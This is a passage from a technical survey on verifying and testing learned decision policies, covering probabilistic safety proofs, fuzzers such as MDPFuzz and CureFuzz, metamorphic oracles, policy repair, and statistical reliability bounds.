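If each loading action has a small chance of dropping the package, almost no policy is perfectly safe. A more sensible property is that, even from the worst starting state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below some limit. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to properties of this kind.

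The hard part is that a counterexample is now a collection of paths. Suppose the limit is 5% and the search finds two unsafe paths, each with a probability of 3%. If both can begin in the same state, the total is 6% and the policy exceeds the limit. If they must begin in different states, these paths give each state a risk of at most 3%, so the alarm may be false. As before, either the environment or the policy may make a path, or a combination of paths, impossible.

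Some safety guarantees cover only a limited period. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, for policies that choose their actions at random. That is enough for a short task, but even a tiny risk per run adds up over long use.

The 2026 experiments used block-stacking, tile and transport tasks, networks of the same three sizes as before, and limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. The program narrowed down the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state, and counted an analysis as complete when the remaining interval was at most five percentage points wide. It completed 16 of 32 cases. These are the results for one of the tasks, stacking four blocks with policies that ignore the cost of moves:

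| Units per layer | Action filter | Worst-case probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | no | 37–41% | 18 seconds |
| 16 | yes | 41–65% | reached the limit |
| 32 | no | 25–27% | 33 seconds |
| 32 | yes | 19–100% | reached the limit |
| 64 | no | 17–19% | 2 hours 6 minutes |

In the first row, the policy has at least a 37% chance of putting too many blocks on the table from some starting state, and no starting state has a risk above 41%. Computing these bounds took 18 seconds. In the second row, the program ran out of time or memory while the interval was still 24 percentage points wide. This is enough to prove that the policy breaks a limit of 40% and meets a limit of 65%.

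A completed analysis does not necessarily prove a policy safe. In ten of the 16 completed cases, the worst-case probability was at least 95%, and in the other six it was between 17% and 41%. These are worst cases over all permitted starts, so the typical risk may be much lower, but these proofs would not justify operating such a policy. In 13 of the 16 unfinished cases, the upper limit on this probability was still 100%.

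#### Why an action filter makes the proof harder

Before the policy chooses an action, an *action filter* removes those that are impossible in the current state. Engineers like it because it makes training easier, but it makes verification harder. Verification was unfinished in nine of the 13 cases with a filter, compared with seven of the 19 without one.

Suppose a network scores three actions: load, drive and unload. Without a filter, the policy chooses load if load scores higher than drive and higher than unload, which gives the solver two simple inequalities. With a filter that rules out impossible actions, load must be possible, and drive and unload must each be either impossible or lower-scoring. The solver then has two cases to consider for each of those other actions, on top of the cases inside the network. In the probabilistic version, filtered policies also tend to produce counterexamples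 of thousands of unlikely paths, which the program has to examine together.

Leaving out the filter makes the proof easier, partly because the proof then shows less. In these models, a policy that chooses an impossible action stops, and it counts as safe because a stopped truck can't overload anything. Engineers who will use a filter in service should therefore verify the policy with the filter on, even though this takes longer.

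#### Comparison with general tools

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Only one run succeeded across all the cases: Storm solved a six-block task with the smallest network in 180 seconds, more than twice as long as the specialised program took. The comparison is a little unfair, because these tools weren't designed for neural networks and the team used a straightforward translation. It is still good evidence that engineers can't expect to feed a learned policy into an existing model checker and get an answer.

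### Job schedulers and tree ensembles

Researchers have also applied verification to Decima, a scheduler closer to real use that assigns computing jobs to a cluster of machines. Each job is a set of stages, some of which must wait for others. A graph neural network scores every stage that is ready, and Decima schedules the one with the highest score next.

*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) checked whether Decima is *strategy-proof*, meaning that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by giving false information about them. Without this property, users have a reason to lie, and everyone may wait longer.

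Decima's graph network passes information back and forth between linked stages, so it has more than 100 layers when written out as an ordinary network. Most verification tools are designed for fewer than 20. Bounds calculated from the inputs alone become far too loose at that depth, so Wu and colleagues also calculate bounds backwards from the bad outcome. In their small worked example, the inputs limit one unit to between −0.1 and 1, but the bad outcome would require that unit to be at most −1.5. This proves the bad outcome is impossible without the solver having to split any cases.

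The researchers checked both single decisions and sequences of decisions, since a user could submit a job that affects the schedule only later. Most of the graph stays the same from one step to the next, so their program reuses most of its constraints. Decima was strategy-proof for most, but not all, of the job profiles they examined (the "vast majority", according to *Marabou 2.0*). Each proof covers one job profile and small variations on it, so the results don't show how often users of a real cluster could gain by lying.

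Many learned decision rules use trees rather than neural networks. A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to the state and ends in an action or a score. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) defines it as a division of all possible inputs into regions, with one output for each region. A *tree ensemble* combines the outputs of many trees. A solver has no ReLUs to handle, but the number of possible combinations of regions still multiplies with each added tree. Ten trees with eight regions each have up to 1.1 billion combinations, although many are impossible because their regions don't overlap. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues applied predicate abstraction to such policies in a paper at ICAPS's *Workshop on Reliable Data-Driven Planning and Scheduling* (2024). States are grouped in the same way as for neural networks, and only the constraints that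 describe the policy's choice in a state are different.

### Are simpler policies worth it?

A single decision tree is much easier to check than an ensemble or a network. Written as a tree, the depot policy has three rules for loading:

- with nothing aboard, load if at least two packages are waiting;
- with one aboard, load if at least three are waiting;
- with two aboard, load if at least four are waiting.

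An engineer can see immediately that the last rule is dangerous and delete it without affecting the others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) showed how to learn tree policies that can be verified efficiently, but left open whether a program could repair their errors automatically.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, have since built such a program. It starts with a box containing all the starting states, splits it wherever the tree's action changes, works out where each piece goes in one step, and repeats. If a piece might enter an unsafe region, the program traces it back to an earlier point and retrains the tree from there, because the policy can no longer recover by the time it fails.

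On MountainCar, where a car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley, the program turned a policy that had failed verification into one that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position in 53 of 60 runs. The runs are not fully independent, because they include pairs of trees from the same original training. On CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, earlier work on trees had proved ten steps safe. The program raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of the 200 needed for a full proof.

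The CartPole policies already had nearly perfect average scores, but none of them passed verification for 200 steps, and the proof for one covered only 27 steps. Even on a textbook problem, then, a simple policy and an excellent average score are not enough to get a proof. The failures don't show that the policies were bad, because the boxes are slightly larger than the true set of reachable states, so this method can raise false alarms.

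Making a network smaller can also make its policy less safe. In the four-block results above, the network with 16 units per layer took 18 seconds to analyse and had a worst-case risk of about 40%. The one with 64 units took two hours and had a risk of under 20%. Only one network of each size was compared, so the trend may not be general. Still, two hours of computing is worthwhile to halve the risk, because verification happens once per network and the policy may run every day.

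A simpler policy is probably worth some loss in performance if engineers actually prove something that matters about it, but the loss is much harder to justify if they don't. The policies in these experiments are also far smaller than those in use elsewhere. The largest networks here have 4,096 weights between their hidden layers, while the driving policy CaRL has about two million parameters and is small by current standards. For a policy of that size, engineers may do better to keep it and add a *shield*, a simpler program that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs.

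### What every proof assumes

**The model of the environment must be correct.** The depot proof assumes that the total number of packages never rises. If two more arrive while the truck is at the depot with two aboard, the state becomes x = 2 and y = 4, and the policy loads a third package. The proof is still valid, but only for a depot that receives no new packages. The policy must also receive the correct state. If a faulty sensor reports an empty truck when two packages are aboard and two are waiting, the score is 2 and the policy loads again. Marzari and colleagues list the need for an accurate model among the field's open problems, since most methods require known or closely approximated dynamics and real systems rarely match their models exactly.

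Engineers can allow for some of this by including new arrivals or sensor errors in the model. A proof for the wider model is more useful, but it is harder to obtain and may not exist. For example, the depot policy is unsafe when the model includes new arrivals.

The depot policy never carries three packages, but it also never finishes the job. After the first delivery, two packages are waiting. The policy loads one, the score falls to 0, and the truck leaves with a single package. When it returns, one package is left and the score is 1, but the policy loads a package only if the score exceeds 1. The truck drives off empty, comes back, and repeats this forever. No safety proof would reveal the problem, because driving empty is safe. Engineers would need to verify a separate property, for example that every package eventually arrives. Amir and colleagues used Marabou to look for endless loops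 of this kind in a real robot navigation system.

**The solver is correct.** Solvers are large programs and may contain bugs. When Marabou concludes that no counterexample exists, it can output a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks step by step. Some of Marabou's features do not yet support this, including the mode that spreads the work over several processors.

**A proof applies only to the exact network that was verified.** Changing a single constant can invalidate the result. If retraining turned the depot's score into ReLU(y − x + 2), the policy would load a third package on its first trip. Converting a network to run on different hardware can also change its choices. To use some of the general model checkers, Vinzent and colleagues had to replace the network's decimal numbers with whole numbers of limited precision, and they warn that the converted policy may not behave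 exactly like the original. Compressing a network to fit a vehicle's computer is a similar change, so the proof should be about the compressed version.

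## How do you test a policy when nobody knows the right action?

Most learned policies are too large to prove safe, so engineers test them by running them in a simulator from many starting states. They then need a test oracle to decide whether the policy behaved correctly in each run. The oracle can't always judge this from the outcome alone. A collision may have been unavoidable, for example if a car pulled out two metres ahead of a fast-moving truck, and recognising that a delivery in 15 actions was inefficient requires knowing that 11 would have been enough.

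Knowing the best possible behaviour from every state would let engineers judge every run, but computing it is usually too slow, which is often why they trained a policy. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) use a less demanding criterion, under which a state counts as a bug only if some other policy would have done better from it.

This condition rules out many apparent bugs. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) tested a policy for LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on its legs, and found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. Most of the driving planner Mosaic's collisions on nuPlan were also unavoidable.

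### How large is a bug?

Let C(s) be the cost of following the policy from state s until it reaches the goal, or infinity if it never does. As before, h\*(s) is the cost of the best plan from s. The state s is a bug if C(s) > h\*(s), and the size of the bug is

C(s) − h\*(s).

A policy that delivers the depot's four packages one at a time has a bug of size 4, because it takes 15 actions instead of 11. If the truck drives in circles forever when a plan exists, the bug's size is infinite. If no plan exists, failing to reach the goal is not a bug.

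When actions have random results, engineers can compare probabilities of failure instead. A state s is a bug if F(s) > F\*(s), where F(s) is the probability that the policy fails from s and F\*(s) is the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. A policy that crashes 3% of the time on an icy road has no bug there if no policy could crash less often.

Bounds on h\*(s) are often enough to test a policy without knowing the exact value. The cost of any plan that works from s is an upper bound, since an optimal plan can't have a higher cost. An admissible heuristic gives a lower bound, since it never overestimates h\*(s).

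Suppose the depot now serves several customers, and the policy takes 14 actions to deliver three waiting packages. A planner searches for a few seconds and finds a plan with 9 actions. This confirms the bug and shows that the policy takes at least 14 − 9 = 5 more actions than necessary. The excess could be larger, because a shorter plan may exist. The simple depot heuristic counts two actions for each waiting package, so every plan needs at least 6 actions, and the excess is at most 14 − 6 = 8.

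If a stronger method had instead proved a lower bound of 14, no plan could be shorter than the policy's run, so the run would be optimal. Often the search finds no shorter plan and no method proves a high enough bound. If the best plan found has 16 actions and the best lower bound is 10, the state remains suspect. A longer search might settle the question, but failing to find a shorter plan doesn't prove that the policy's run is optimal.

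Steinmetz and colleagues tried several oracles on policies learned with ASNets, neural networks designed for planning, and report that the oracles found bugs effectively.

### Making the task easier

Planners and admissible heuristics usually need a domain model, but engineers may have only a simulator. Eniser and colleagues adapted *metamorphic testing*, a method from software engineering, to confirm bugs without a model. The method checks whether two outputs relate to each other as they should, even when nobody knows the correct value of either. For example, opening a new road can't make the shortest route across a city longer, so a route-finding program that returns a longer route after the road opens has a bug.

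The new road is a *relaxation*, a change that can only make a task easier. More precisely, state t relaxes state s if, for every policy that starts from s, there is a policy from t that succeeds whenever the first one does, given the same random events. Now suppose that tests show the policy failing more often from the easier state t than from s. Then

F(t) > F(s) ≥ F\*(s) ≥ F\*(t).

The first inequality is the test result. The second holds because no policy fails less often than the best one, and the third because t is easier than s. Together they give F(t) > F\*(t), so we know t is a bug without calculating F\*.

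For example, suppose the depot's policy learned from a dispatcher who always sent the truck out full. Given four packages, the policy delivers them in two full loads. Now suppose one of the four is already at the customer's at the start. The task is no harder, because any plan for four packages still works if the truck skips that one. But the policy delivers two packages, loads the third and then waits forever for a fourth to fill the truck. It has a bug, because it solved the original task and failed one that is no harder.

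Eniser and colleagues automated the test as follows:

1. Run the policy from a test state with a fixed sequence of random events. Continue only if it fails.
2. Make the state slightly harder, for example by adding a car at a safe distance.
3. Run the policy from the harder state with the same random events.
4. If it succeeds there, the original failure was avoidable, so report a bug. Otherwise return to step 2, up to 500 times.

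The program can also start from a test state where the policy succeeds, create easier versions of it, and look for one where the policy fails.

One test environment, a two-lane motorway, was simple enough to compare the method with an exact oracle. The exact oracle found 589 bugs on average and the metamorphic oracle found 553. With a single fixed sequence of random events, which is much faster, they found 80 and 71. A simpler rule, that the policy shouldn't change its action when the task gets easier, found only 40.

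Fixing the random events in a test can make bad luck look like a bug. If a truck takes the road that is usually faster and meets an accident, it would have done better on the other road, but its choice may still have been right. Such false alarms were rare in LunarLander, where 98% of the bugs found with one sequence of random events were also bugs when the policy's average results were compared.

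The proof also depends on the easier state really being easier. On the simulated motorway, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one leaves the policy at least as much room. In real traffic, the car behind the missing one might speed up and close a gap that the policy needed. In the other two environments, Eniser and colleagues lowered the ground under the spacecraft and smoothed the terrain for a walking robot. These changes plausibly make the task easier, but nobody proved that they do.

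A metamorphic oracle can't show that a policy is free of bugs, either. If a policy crashed from every state, the program would report no bugs, because it would never find a harder state from which the policy succeeded. The changes to the state must also be small. If a change is too large, the policy will probably succeed from every easier state and fail from every harder one, so comparing them won't reveal any bugs.

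The same approach can find unnecessary steps. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) told a simulated household robot to find a toilet, and it took 367 steps. When they added an intermediate goal on the way, it took 113. The second route also reaches the toilet, so the first wasted at least 254 steps.

Wu and colleagues also tried replacing one of the robot's actions, making the goal stricter, and changing irrelevant details such as the furniture's material. None of these changes should make the best route shorter. They detected wasted effort in 31.9% of cases on average across four planning models.

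### Finding states worth testing

An oracle is useful only if the tests include states where the policy goes wrong. The simplest way to generate states is a *random walk*, which takes random actions from an ordinary initial state. The program then runs the policy from the state where the walk ends.

Eniser and colleagues use *fuzzing*, which repeatedly changes test inputs at random and keeps the promising ones for further changes. Their program starts from a state in its pool or, 20% of the time, from a new starting state. It then takes a short random walk and adds the state it reaches to the pool if that state is far enough from every state already there.

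Purely random actions worked badly in LunarLander because a spacecraft that fires its engines at random soon reaches states where a crash is unavoidable. Drawing actions from the policy's own probabilities in some walks raised the average number of bugs found from 22.5 to 59.1. Requiring new states to differ from old ones cut the number from 336.2 to 59.1, but the bugs were more varied.

A program can also bias the walk by making some next states more likely than others. Steinmetz and colleagues favoured states where the policy performed badly, states unlike those already seen, or both. They found more bugs this way than with unbiased walks.

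A random walk from a real starting state reaches only states that can occur. A program that edits the state directly may create impossible ones, such as six packages at a depot that never has more than four. The policy may never reach some possible states through its own actions, but a bug in such a state is still worth fixing if an unexpected event, such as a driver leaving early, could bring that state about.

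### Why code coverage says little about a network

Software engineers often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Coverage is useful for hand-written code because a line that no test runs could contain any mistake. In the Remote Agent, for example, a test that never triggered a camera fault could not run the instructions for repairing one.

A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test runs all of its code. Recording which units are active is a little more informative, but two tests could be enough to switch every unit both on and off. They would cover only two of the billions of on-off combinations that even a small network can have.

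Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage of the policy's behaviour. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer from 2022, uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each run's sequence of states is, given the runs so far. It keeps a test input for further mutation if the sequence is unusual or if the policy earned less reward than before the mutation. Its developers reported that the coverage measure helped it find more faults.

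Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, came to a different conclusion. They found serious defects in the original code:

- In a cooperative navigation task, the program stored references to starting states instead of copies. The states changed during each run, so the pool filled up with final states.
- In the same task, the program calculated slightly altered inputs to see how sensitive the policy was to them, but never ran the policy on them.
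- In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, about 20% of mutations changed nothing, because someone had disabled the instructions that prevented this.
- The version without the coverage measure, which the developers needed for comparison, existed for only one of the four tasks. Even there, it still spent time calculating coverage that it didn't use.

After Mazouni and colleagues corrected the code, the version without coverage found more faults on three of the four tasks, all except the driving simulator CARLA. On the navigation task, they could reproduce the original result only with the defects present, which suggests that the original evaluation used the defective code.

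They then rewrote the program from the published description and ran it on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests in each run. This time the version without coverage found at least as many faults on every task, and 33% more in CARLA. Changing the settings didn't make the coverage measure worthwhile. On six of the seven tasks, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating coverage than running tests.

Both versions did better than random testing on six tasks, so the rest of MDPFuzz was useful. On LunarLander, all three methods did equally well. Mazouni and colleagues tested the LunarLander policy on four million evenly spaced inputs and found that it failed on about 0.5% of them, and that the failures were clustered. A good fuzzer should have been able to exploit those clusters, but neither version of MDPFuzz did.

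### Comparing fuzzers

A fuzzer may find the same flaw thousands of times. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) searches for varied faults using *quality diversity*, a method that sorts runs by how the policy behaved. For the depot, a program might sort runs by the number of trips and the share of trips with a half-empty truck. The program keeps the test with the lowest reward in each category, mutates the tests it has kept, and sorts the new runs the same way. Mazouni and colleagues report that this finds more varied faults without more tests.

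*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes CureFuzz, a fuzzer that uses a different measure of novelty. CureFuzz trains one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights stay fixed, on each state it encounters. The prediction error is larger for unfamiliar states, so the fuzzer favours tests that lead to large errors.

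In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three tasks. Each method ran for 12 hours on each task, with five repetitions. They chose policies that rarely failed from random starts, with failure rates of 1.1% in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA.

They counted a crash only if a second, separately trained policy succeeded from the same start, which is good evidence that the first policy could have avoided it. This check misses bugs that both policies share, but those should be fairly rare, since the second policies failed from at most 2.5% of random starts. These are the average numbers of distinct crashes:

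| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | at random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | favours inputs where small changes matter most | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | quality diversity | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | generates unusual inputs with a neural network | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | favours unfamiliar states | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
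| SeqDivFuzz | stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, mainly because it is fast. In BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000 tests, while SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400. In CARLA, every method ran only about 2,000 tests, so choosing them well mattered more. The ranking in CARLA is uncertain, however, because the standard deviation of the results was 55% of the average for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz.

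The counts are also a poor measure of how many separate flaws a policy has. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if they have different starting inputs or follow different paths. When they grouped similar paths, MDPFuzz's CARLA crashes fell into two groups, compared with about six for random testing and ten for G-Model. Different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting inputs, so engineers would probably learn more by combining several methods than by running one for longer.

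The counts also don't measure how often a policy would fail in use. About 15% of MDPFuzz's tests in CARLA caused a crash, roughly twice the failure rate from random starts, because the fuzzer searches for failures. For the same reason, engineers can't infer a failure rate directly from a fuzzing run that finds none. They need randomly chosen tests and statistics for that.

### Which decision was wrong?

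A bug state shows that the policy goes wrong somewhere after that state, but not where. Suppose a truck passes the last filling station with its tank almost empty and runs out of fuel three actions later. By the last of those actions, no policy could have completed the delivery, so the mistake came earlier.

In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) call a state *safe* if some policy can avoid failure from it. A *fault* is an action that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. In the example, the fault is driving past the filling station.

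If actions always have the same result, a run that has become unsafe stays unsafe. A program can therefore find the fault by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a run of 100 decisions, this takes about seven checks. This search doesn't work when results are random, because the truck may return to a safe state by luck, and the policy can then make another fatal mistake.

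Each check can also be slow. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) developed fuzzing, oracles and fault analysis for tasks with random results. The best existing algorithm for checking whether a state is safe worked well on the benchmarks, but Schmalz and Jain show that its running time can grow exponentially with the number of states. Their alternative avoids this exponential growth and is about as fast on tasks that suit the older algorithm.

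For wasted effort, the size of a bug splits exactly into losses from individual decisions. If action a, with cost c(a), leads from state s to s′, its loss is

c(a) + h\*(s′) − h\*(s).

The loss is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The losses over a run that reaches the goal add up to the size of the bug, because all the h\* terms cancel except the one for the starting state.

The policy that delivers four packages one at a time loses actions at two of its departures. Before the first, the best way to finish takes 10 more actions. Driving off with one package uses one action and leaves 11 more, so the loss is 1 + 11 − 10 = 2. The second departure with one package loses nothing, because the three remaining packages need two trips anyway, so an engineer would be wrong to blame every half-empty departure. The third loses another 2, and the two losses together account for the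 whole difference between the policy's 15 actions and the optimal 11.

### Repairing the policy

Once engineers know which decision was wrong, they have to correct it without making other decisions worse. This is fairly easy with a single decision tree, like the one with the depot's three loading rules. In a tree ensemble, changing one tree's output for a state also changes it for every other state in the same region of that tree. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends fault detection to fixing faults in these policies.

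Engineers usually have to retrain a neural network to repair it. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024) describes a method that uses fuzzing to find examples of safe behaviour in situations where the policy was unsafe, then trains the policy on those examples.

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, go further and test the policy throughout its training. They first generate a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with an easier and a harder version. After every 2% of the training, they run the policy on the pairs and record the easier state as a bug if the policy consistently earns less reward there. Some of the later training runs then start from these bugs, with probability

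p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ measures how much the reward varies from one run to the next, and α is a limit that they set to 0.5 in most cases. When training is unstable, Δ is large and most runs start from ordinary states, so the policy is less likely to forget how to handle them.

They tried this on six tasks and compared policies with similar rewards. Testing during training clearly reduced the number of bugs on two tasks (LunarLander and a motorway), reduced it slightly on two others, and gave mixed results on the remaining two. At a simulated road junction, policies in one reward range had more bugs than ordinarily trained policies. The method also produced high-reward policies slightly less often.

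Eniser and colleagues report how the number of bugs was distributed, but not how many bugs were removed in total. They also counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting states, so the policies may have improved less on other states.

Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes that each method had found, mixed with ordinary experience, then ran the same method for another 12 hours. They also tested each retrained policy on 1,000 random starts. The original policy had failed from about 16 of these:

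| Source of the crashes | Crashes before | Crashes after | Failures in 1,000 random starts | New failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | 13 | 9 |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | 19 | 15 |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | 13 | 11 |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 17 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | 16 | 14 |

After retraining on the crashes QDFuzz had found, the policy failed slightly more often from random starts than before, although QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes. Retraining on these crashes would therefore look like the best repair if QDFuzz were the only test. In every row, most of the remaining failures were new, so retraining had fixed most of the old failures but introduced others.

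Retraining on the crashes CureFuzz found did not reduce the number it found afterwards, whereas He and colleagues had reported a 73% drop. The two results come from different policies and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. CureFuzz's crash count may also be a poor measure of this repair. In the main comparison, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, the same as the number of starting inputs, so the count may depend partly on how many inputs it is given.

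Testing a repaired policy with a different fuzzer can completely change the result. After the policy was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 6,502 crashes instead of 4,399. Retraining on the 85 crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had looked like the weakest method, was the only repair that reduced the crash count for all six methods, by 2% to 79.5%. This was one policy on one task, so SeqDivFuzz may not be the best source of training data elsewhere. But engineers who retrain a policy on the bugs from one fuzzer should test the result with another.

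## How much can trials and statistics promise?

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, engineers count its failures on test situations drawn at random in the proportions in which they occur in practice, rather than generated by fuzzing.

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a failure before they can use trials to estimate how often a system fails. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability as the probability that the system plans and carries out a successful response to each request before its deadline. By this definition, a planner can fail without having a bug, as the Remote Agent's planner did in ground tests when it ran out of time.

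### Trials without a failure

Suppose a policy fails each trial independently with probability p. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the policy will get through 1,000 trials 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need enough trials that a policy with p = 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

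0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The answer is 2,995 trials. For small probabilities, the number is close to 3/p.

The 95% describes the test, not the policy. If a team trains 100 policies that each fail on average once in 1,000 trials and tests them all, about five will pass. If the team then installs one of those five, that policy's clean record will overstate its reliability.

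The trials must also be independent. Suppose they come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, perhaps because all ten deliveries in a group happen on the same snowy morning. Then 2,990 trials count as only 299 independent ones, which is enough to show that p is below 1 in 100. If a trial fails and the engineers retrain the policy, they must start counting again because the policy is new. A test that allows one failure, with no retraining, needs about 4,740 trials.

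### Three trillion landings

In a talk at the 2022 ICAPS workshop, Airbus researcher Teichteil-Koenigsbuch described a system that would take over from the pilot as a last resort, divert to another airport and land. The probability of landing successfully at the chosen airport had to be at least 1 − 10⁻¹². To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 trillion landings without a failure. At one simulated landing per second, that would take about 95,000 years.

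*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the classic argument that testing cannot establish the level of reliability that life-critical software requires. Its example is a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait about 114 years.

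Butler and Finelli also considered getting around the problem by correcting bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

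The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, any two fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they fail together once in 10 million hours, because the teams tend to misunderstand the same things. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so engineers could easily conclude that the versions were independent when they weren't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on the same recordings could easily fail together too, since neither has been trained on the situations missing from those recordings.

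Butler and Finelli describe an exception to their own argument. Testing can demonstrate a very low failure probability if a system acts rarely and engineers can test it much faster than real time. A decision about diversion may qualify. A million processors, each simulating one landing per second, would finish 3 trillion landings in about five weeks. However, the result would apply to real landings only if the simulator accurately modeled events that happen once in a trillion flights.

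### Prior evidence and system structure

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved some of its properties or operated an earlier version for years. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such evidence with trial results. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor only needs to state a partial belief about the failure rate, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is below this value", rather than a complete probability distribution. The method then uses the most pessimistic distribution that fits this belief.

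Suppose an assessor is already 80% confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. In the most pessimistic case, there is an 80% chance that p is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence is

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

The Bayesian calculation reaches a 95% probability that the claim is true after 1,731 trials. The ordinary calculation, which uses no prior belief, takes 2,995 trials to reach 95% confidence, though this confidence is not quite the same as the probability that the claim is true. An assessor who starts out 90% confident in the claim needs only 830 trials, and one who starts at 50% needs 3,270, which is more than the ordinary calculation requires.

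*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this method could make the testing of autonomous vehicles feasible if confidence is already fairly high. The method helps much less with the Airbus target. An assessor who is 80% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻¹³ still needs 1.7 trillion successful landings to be 95% confident that it is at most 10⁻¹². Even an assessor who starts out 94% confident needs over 200 billion. Nearly all of the confidence would have to come from prior evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify it for a learned component. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that driving software can't be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

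Another reply is to change the system so that engineers have less to prove statistically. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designs in which only a few components interact, and in simple ways, so that engineers can analyse the reliability of the whole. The diversion system is a good candidate because it acts only as a last resort. Suppose it takes over on one flight in 100,000. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per diversion would then mean one failed diversion per billion flights, and engineers could support the 1-in-10,000 figure with about 30,000 trials. However, the trials would have to resemble the flights on which the system takes over, which might involve smoke in the cockpit or a storm over the nearest airport.

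### Simulating the closed loop

Many policies fail often enough for engineers to estimate the failure rate directly. *Statistical model checking* simulates the policy and its environment together many times, calculates the share of runs that violate a property, and bounds the error of that estimate. Gros and colleagues applied this to neural policies in 2022 under the name deep statistical model checking. Mazouni and colleagues explain in their review that the method treats the network as a black box, using only the action it outputs in each state. The method also requires an executable formal model of the task.

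The number of runs comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the share observed in k independent runs, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when the number of runs k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), as *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) sets out. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) therefore requires 18,445 runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact calculation, needs fewer than 10,000 even in its worst case, when p̂ is one half.

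The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so a network with two million parameters needs no more runs than one with 200, although each run may take longer. It doesn't include the number of possible states either, so the method still works on tasks far too large for the proofs described earlier.

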